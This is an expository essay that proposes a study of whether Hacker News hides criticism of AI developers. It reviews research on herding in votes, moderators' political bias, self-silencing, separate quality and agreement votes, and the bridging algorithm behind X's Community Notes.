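Researchers would have to start recording before anything disappears. For perhaps six months, they could save every new story and comment about a technology company within a minute after it appears, then check each one again after ten minutes, an hour, six hours, a day and a week. For stories, they would record the points, rank and any "flagged" or "dead" label. Hacker News doesn't show readers the scores of other people's comments, so for comments they would record fading, position in the thread, and whether the comment was marked dead or restored.

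People rather than a sentiment classifier should then decide which company each post is about and whether it is critical or favourable. A complaint about ChatGPT can also be praise for Claude, which a single "negative" label would not record.

Next, both AI enthusiasts and sceptics should rate the posts' quality without knowing how many votes each post received or what happened to it. They would score each post's accuracy, relevance, civility and novelty, with the company's name replaced by "Company A". This won't always hide the company's identity, since anyone who follows the news will recognise a chatbot that kept bringing up South Africa. Comparing the enthusiasts' scores with the sceptics' would show how much the raters' views affect their ratings.

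Each critical comment is paired with a favourable one of similar quality and length, posted in the same thread at about the same time by an author with a similar record on the site. Both comments come from the same thread because a penalty on the story reduces the audience for both. Paired stories should also match in outlet and in whether they repeat old news.

The researchers can then compare how long the two groups stay visible. Some comments will have a shorter record than others, and a standard formula allows for this:

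S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of comments still visible and under observation at the start of each period up to time t, and d is the number that disappear during that period. If 10 of 100 comments vanish in the first hour, and 7 of the 70 that researchers are still following vanish in the second, the estimated share visible after two hours is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The formula assumes that comments researchers stopped following were no more likely to vanish than the rest. Tracking visibility over time would also reveal posts that disappeared for the few hours that mattered and later came back.

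A gap between critical and favourable posts about AI developers wouldn't be enough, because users might treat complaints about every company that way. The study therefore needs the same comparison for companies outside AI, such as database vendors. The possible results, at equal quality, would point to different causes:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Critical and favourable AI posts vanish equally often, and no more than other posts | No suppression large enough for the study to detect |
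| Both vanish more often than posts on other subjects | Users are tired of AI |
| Critical posts vanish more often for every kind of company | Users dislike complaints |
| Critical posts vanish more often only for AI developers | Suppression of criticism of AI developers |
| Critical posts vanish more often only for OpenAI and start-ups that Y Combinator funded | The owner's financial interest |

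The samples would have to be large. Suppose that 15 percent of critical AI posts disappear, compared with 10 percent of favourable AI posts and 10 percent of both critical and favourable posts about other companies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,250 posts of each of the four kinds, or somewhat fewer if the matching works well. Testing OpenAI separately from xAI would require more posts. Collecting that many is probably feasible for comments but difficult for stories.

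Randomly choosing which of two nearly identical posts to publish would give a cleaner comparison. But on a real forum, this would mean posting made-up opinions to people who hadn't agreed to take part, and regular users might notice the pattern.

To learn who or what made a post disappear, researchers would also need Hacker News's records of flags, software penalties and moderators' demotions, with account names removed. The demotions matter most for the charge against Y Combinator, because a moderator can demote a story that no user has flagged. Users' reasons for flagging, which dang plans to collect, would also help.

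The quality ratings could conceal a bias. Raters who share the forum's taste for calm, technical prose will mark down an angry comment about an AI company, and the analysis will attribute its disappearance to low quality. Researchers should therefore publish the results both with and without the adjustment for quality. If critical posts are hidden more often only in the unadjusted results, the remaining disagreement is about whether the forum's standards are fair to angry people.

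## Experiments on voting and studies of removed comments

A forum comment may get a low score because readers disliked it or because they copied the first vote. Researchers can separate these causes by casting the first vote themselves, at random. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, run on a news site where users vote on each other's comments.

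### A random first vote

The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Some comments got a false upvote, some a false downvote and the rest neither. The assignment was random, so the groups were equally good on average, and a lasting difference in their scores would have to come from the false vote.

A false upvote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to upvote the comment, and final scores were 25 percent higher on average. False downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, explains that some readers added downvotes while others upvoted to correct the false one, and the two reactions cancelled out.

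Upvotes attracted more upvotes in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in discussions of information technology or economics. This is weak evidence that a technology forum is less prone to the effect, though voting in a thread about Musk or Grok may be more like voting in a political discussion.

The correction effect may do less to protect unpopular comments from a hostile early vote, because it depends on sympathetic readers to cast the correcting votes. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, told MIT News that "friends" step in to counteract a false downvote. A critic on a forum full of enthusiasts has fewer friends. Suppose a tenth of the readers who share a commenter's view respond to a false downvote with an upvote, and a tenth of those who oppose it add another downvote. Among 100 evenly split readers, the comment gets five more votes each way, but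 if 80 of them oppose it, it gets two upvotes and eight downvotes. An average over all comments could easily hide this difference, because most comments don't take an unpopular position.

Early upvotes can also hurt a minority view. On the same forum, a comment that most readers agree with is more likely to get a quick upvote, which then attracts more upvotes. If two equally good comments would each have finished with 20 points, a 25 percent boost to one puts it five points ahead, even if nobody downvotes the other.

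On Reddit, where users post and vote in thousands of separate communities, false downvotes did lasting damage. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, had a program cast random votes there for several months from September 2013, and recorded the scores four days after each post or comment entered the experiment:

| | After a false upvote | After a false downvote |
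|---|---|---|
| Posts (93,019) | Final score 11.0% higher | Final score 5.2% lower |
| Comments (96,486) | No significant change in the average | Final score 37.4% lower |

The two sites order comments differently, which may explain why the results differed. The site in the 2013 experiment listed comments by time, so a downvote didn't move them. Reddit sorts them by votes and shows only the top 200 by default, so in a long thread a single downvote can hide a comment before anyone can offset the downvote. Hacker News also sorts comments partly by votes, so it is probably closer to Reddit.

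The figure of 37.4 percent is less reliable than it looks. Every comment was equally likely to get an upvote, a downvote or no vote, so each group should contain about 32,160 comments, but 35,704 got an upvote and only 28,952 got no vote. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so either the program didn't assign the votes evenly or more comments went missing from some groups than from others. A few very popular comments also dominate the averages, since most comments never get a vote. The smaller effects on posts are more trustworthy because the groups of posts are nearly equal in size.

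Later researchers have looked for the same influence without casting false votes. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate how an answer's rank and earlier votes affect its chance of an upvote. In a community about politics, answers were more likely to be upvoted when their earlier votes were mostly positive, and less likely when they appeared further down the page. A site could use such estimates to correct its scores, but their accuracy depends on how well the model separates an answer's quality from the effects of its rank and earlier votes.

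Simulated readers cannot yet replace real ones. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a rerun of the first-vote experiment with language models as the voters. The model had information that an early upvote should attract more upvotes, yet all 12 simulated readers upvoted the comment whatever its starting score.

These experiments assigned votes regardless of what a comment said, so they show that early votes can magnify a bias, but not that voters are biased against criticism. Ordinary preferences about writing also affect scores. *The Language of Approval* (2025), an analysis of 11 million Reddit posts, found that posts framed as broad prompts for discussion had about 43 percent higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help. Clear writing also raised the odds. A request for help with Grok crashing will therefore tend to score lower than a question about where chatbots are heading,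 even if voters have nothing against complaints about Grok.

### What downvoted users do next

Votes also affect what people write afterwards. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four sites: CNN, the right-wing news site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop.

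The researchers analyzed existing votes rather than casting their own. They trained software to predict from a comment's wording what share of its votes would be upvotes, and used the prediction as a measure of quality. They then paired users who had similar records and had written comments of equal predicted quality, where readers had liked one user's comment and disliked the other's, and compared each user's next three comments.

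Downvoted users wrote worse comments afterwards, and upvoted users didn't improve. Downvoted users also posted about 30 percent more often than before, upvoted users about 20 percent more often, and users who got no votes about 15 percent less often. In the following week, downvotes made up a larger share of the votes that downvoted users cast on other people.

Downvoting a critic of an AI company may therefore produce more criticism, but of lower quality. That would complicate the study of Hacker News proposed in the previous section. Researchers who adjusted for quality might correctly find that critics' comments were worse, but miss that earlier downvotes had helped make them worse.

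The evidence for cause and effect is weaker here than in the random-vote experiments. The software's predictions explained only about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings of quality, so readers may have seen differences within a pair that the software missed. On CNN, downvoted users' later comments in the same thread had an upvote share 48 percentage points lower than the software predicted from their wording. Readers may have been punishing the person or disliked a position that the person kept defending.

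A randomized experiment supports the claim that approval encourages people to take part. In *Good Question!*, a study of 22,856 users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave anonymous upvotes to some new questions. Within four weeks, 28.8 percent of the upvoted users had asked another question, compared with 27.1 percent of the rest, and 18.4 percent had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3 percent. A second upvote made no further difference.

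The upvote also made a question easier to find, which brought in answers. Wachs and colleagues attribute much of the increase in answering to this. A forum that ranks a post lower may therefore lose some of its author's later contributions, even if the author never looks at the score.

Approval doesn't always have this effect. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave awards with short messages to randomly chosen Reddit users and found that the recipients were no more active over the next 12 hours. A badge may motivate people less than an answer to their question, and 12 hours is a short time. Replies do seem to matter on Reddit. *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are* (2014) found that users were more likely to return to communities where they had received more replies. Ignoring critics may therefore drive more of them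 away than downvoting them does.

### Moderators and their political opponents

Reddit's communities have volunteer moderators who can remove comments. A University of Michigan team, Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), looked for political bias in those removals in *Politically-biased Moderation drives Echo Chamber Formation*, using removed comments from 1.2 million users. The comments they examined came from over a hundred local communities, and Çıtak (2024), in *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*, puts the total at more than 600 million.

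Reddit doesn't record anyone's politics, so Huang and colleagues inferred them using language-analysis software and network analysis, which looks at patterns of connection. On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), users averaged 58 and moderators 62. The evidence of bias is that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that differed from their own politics. Huang says in Godfrey (2024), *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that this "is not limited to any one side". The averages alone don't show bias, since a moderator can lean left and still treat everyone alike.

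Neither the abstract nor Godfrey's interview gives a figure for how much more likely removal was, and "significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. With a million comments on each side, removal rates of 5.0 and 5.1 percent would differ significantly, though hardly any user would notice. The study is therefore good evidence that moderators' politics and their removals are linked, but the abstract and interview don't show whether the link is large enough to change what readers see.

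Moderators may also remove their opponents' comments more often because those comments are ruder, for instance if people who feel outnumbered write more angrily. Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues controlled for this in the second study of *Censoring Political Opposition Online* by making half the comments on each side offensive. In that study, 540 Americans with a position on abortion rights helped to moderate what they were told was a real forum. Each read 28 comments, half on each side of the issue.

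Participants removed 32.4 percent of the comments that opposed their view (about 4.5 of 14) and 20.6 percent of those that agreed with it (about 2.9 of 14). They were also more willing to ban the author of the opposing comments (21 percent) than the author of the agreeing ones (15 percent). The gap in removals was larger among people who saw their position as part of who they were, and those people favoured their own side even among the polite comments.

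But tone mattered much more than politics. Participants removed 47 percent of the offensive comments and 6 percent of the inoffensive ones. They were recruited online and had no experience of the forum and no fellow moderators to answer to, so the size of the gap may not carry over to Reddit.

The typical participant removed comments from both sides, but more from one. A Hacker News user who flagged this way would probably have passed dang's check for partisan flaggers.

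Bias by volunteers is also a separate question from bias by the companies that own the platforms. Tech Policy Press reviewed research on company bias and found little empirical evidence that the companies over-moderate conservatives.

Comment removals, unlike downvotes, seem to make people say less. Huang and colleagues found that users whose comments moderators had removed wrote less about politics in the same community afterwards. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a University of Florida study in which removals led Reddit users to break fewer rules and write better posts. The two studies may partly reflect the same change, because someone who stops arguing about politics will probably break fewer rules. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the comment deserved to be removed.

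### Opinions that nobody posts

Some criticism may be missing because nobody wrote it. According to the *spiral of silence* theory, people who think they are in a minority keep quiet, which makes the minority look smaller and discourages others from speaking. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) tested this with a survey of 12 political communities on Reddit that received 439 responses. The survey asked only about opinions that members considered acceptable to discuss in their community.

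People who believed most of the community disagreed with them said they would stay silent 72.1 percent of the time, and were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. They were also less likely to upvote other people's posts expressing the minority opinion, so upvotes understate how many people agree with the few who do speak up.

In r/politics, Reddit's large forum for American political news, 58.6 percent of the active members surveyed were liberal, but 74.4 percent of the articles shared there had a liberal slant. Part of that gap could come from self-silencing, a few very active liberal members, or a shortage of conservative outlets on the forum's list of approved sources.

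Self-silencing was more common in communities that members thought had strict moderation, and less common in those they thought were diverse. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show that strict moderation causes the silence. But a forum could have few removals and still contain little criticism if people who expected a hostile reception had stopped posting it.

### Forums about a single AI product

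Reddit has communities devoted to Grok, ChatGPT and Claude. There is no well-documented case of moderators in any of them removing a post because it criticised the developer, though users there do complain of deleted criticism, as they do in most forums.

A convincing record of biased removal would include a saved copy of the post, the removal notice and the rule that the moderators cited, along with similar posts that praised the product or criticised a rival. It would also need to identify the moderators and any ties they have to the developer. A company employee who deletes a complaint is protecting an employer, but a volunteer may just be a fan, like the participants in the abortion experiment who removed more of the other side's comments without anyone asking them to. Moderators might also move complaints into one shared thread to avoid repetition, which would look much like censorship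 to the person whose post disappears.

One reason to watch for the first kind is Huang's remark to Godfrey that social media managers often recommend deleting comments from "haters" so that a brand's page looks uniformly positive. The advice applies to pages that companies run themselves, and it isn't evidence that any AI developer has followed it.

The closest research concerns criticism of moderators rather than products. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) used software that imitates the removal decisions of individual Reddit communities. The researchers tested it on 50 AI-written comments that contained the word "mod" but didn't criticise any moderator. For 34 percent of the communities, the software would have removed more than 80 percent of these comments. The researchers acknowledge that some of the removals were triggered by the comments' unnatural wording. Still, "mod" would hardly be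 such a strong predictor of removal unless moderators had removed many real comments that contained it.

In *The Gray Area* (2026), complaints about moderation are one of the categories of comments that moderators of the same community disagree about. Whether a complaint is removed may therefore depend on which moderator is on duty, though outsiders could mistake the removals for a policy.

### Separate votes for quality and agreement

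An upvote can mean "this is a good comment" or "I agree", and a forum that ranks comments by a single score combines the two. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in using evidence to do good, let users vote separately on a comment's overall quality and on whether they agree with it. Only the quality score affects where the comment appears.

Suppose 10 voters agree with a well-argued comment criticising an AI developer, and 20 disagree. If there is only one kind of vote and everyone votes by agreement, the comment scores −10 and sinks. With separate votes for quality and agreement, the 20 can disagree and still vote that the comment is worth reading. If eight of them vote for its quality, eight vote against and four skip that vote, while all 10 supporters vote for its quality, it scores +10 for quality and −10 for agreement. It stays near the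 top, and readers can see that most voters think it is wrong.

This only works if people use the two votes differently, and the abortion experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do. Its participants were supposed to judge whether comments were appropriate, but their own opinions still affected the result. On a forum with two votes, readers might likewise find more faults in the reasoning of a comment they disagree with. Someone determined to hide the comment can also cast both votes against it.

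No published experiment seems to have tested whether separate votes protect unpopular comments. A forum could run one by offering both votes in randomly chosen threads and a single vote in the rest. Independent readers would need to rate the comments, so that researchers could check whether good but unpopular ones ranked higher in the threads with two votes. Even without an experiment, the forum could check whether the two scores nearly always rise and fall together, which would mean the second vote adds little.

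### Ranking by agreement between opposed groups

X uses a different approach in Community Notes, which lets users write short notes adding context to a post. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X shows it publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core formula, which predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

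rating = μ + hᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × gₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and hᵤ is how generously the user rates notes in general. The numbers fᵤ and gₙ describe the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is positive when the two match. The part of a note's appeal that doesn't depend on viewpoint is iₙ, and X shows the note if iₙ is at least 0.4. The software works out the viewpoints from who rates which notes highly, so nobody has to tell it which side a user is on.

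In this invented example, 90 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 10 have a viewpoint of +1. The baseline is 0.3 and everyone is equally generous (h = 0).

| | Average rating from the 90 | Average rating from the 10 | Average of all 100 | iₙ | gₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.25 | −0.45 | No |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.45 | −0.05 | Yes |

The value of iₙ is the average of the two groups' ratings, counting both groups equally, minus the baseline. For note A, that is (1.0 + 0.1) / 2 − 0.3 = 0.25. Note A would win an ordinary vote, but its support comes almost entirely from one side. Note B is less popular overall but passes because both groups like it. The real system also pulls its estimates towards zero, especially when there are few ratings, so an actual note would need somewhat better ratings than these.

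On a technology forum, the same method could keep a critical comment visible when AI enthusiasts outvote its supporters, if enough of the enthusiasts still consider it good. It wouldn't help a comment that only critics like, however accurate it is. The method also gives a small group a veto. Note A needed an average rating of at least 0.4 from the 10 raters in the smaller group, even though all 90 in the larger group gave it the top rating. A company's supporters could likewise block accurate criticism by refusing to rate it as helpful.

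Notes seem to help once they appear. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which posts got about 50 percent fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10 percent fewer when it took about 48 hours. R Street Institute's *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* mentions a study in which a diverse group of users rated up to 97 percent of notes as entirely accurate. These results are about correcting misleading posts, though. A system can show accurate notes and still hide many equally accurate ones, which is the greater danger for an unpopular view.

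According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), about 69 percent of notes involved disagreement over whether the post was misleading. Disagreement was much lower when the programme was small, and it rose as more people from more places joined.

X may have made the problem worse by rewarding raters for agreeing with the final verdict. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to build a record of ratings that match the system's final verdicts before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, viewpoint also predicted ratings less strongly in the later one.

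Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as raters in the minority going along with the majority to keep their standing. If so, the system is losing the independent disagreement it depends on, since agreement between opposed groups means little if one is copying the other. But Musk completed his purchase of the company in late October 2022, which could also have changed who rated notes and how. The shift was larger among people who had joined before the rule than among newcomers, which fits the interpretation but doesn't rule out the change of owner as a cause.

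Their proposed remedy is to give raters more influence when their ratings are consistent. A rater who regularly disagrees with the majority in a predictable way would keep full influence, while one who rates erratically would lose some. In tests on past data, this method was better than X's own at predicting ratings it hadn't seen. Better predictions could help X reach decisions sooner, but they don't show that the notes the method chose would be more accurate.
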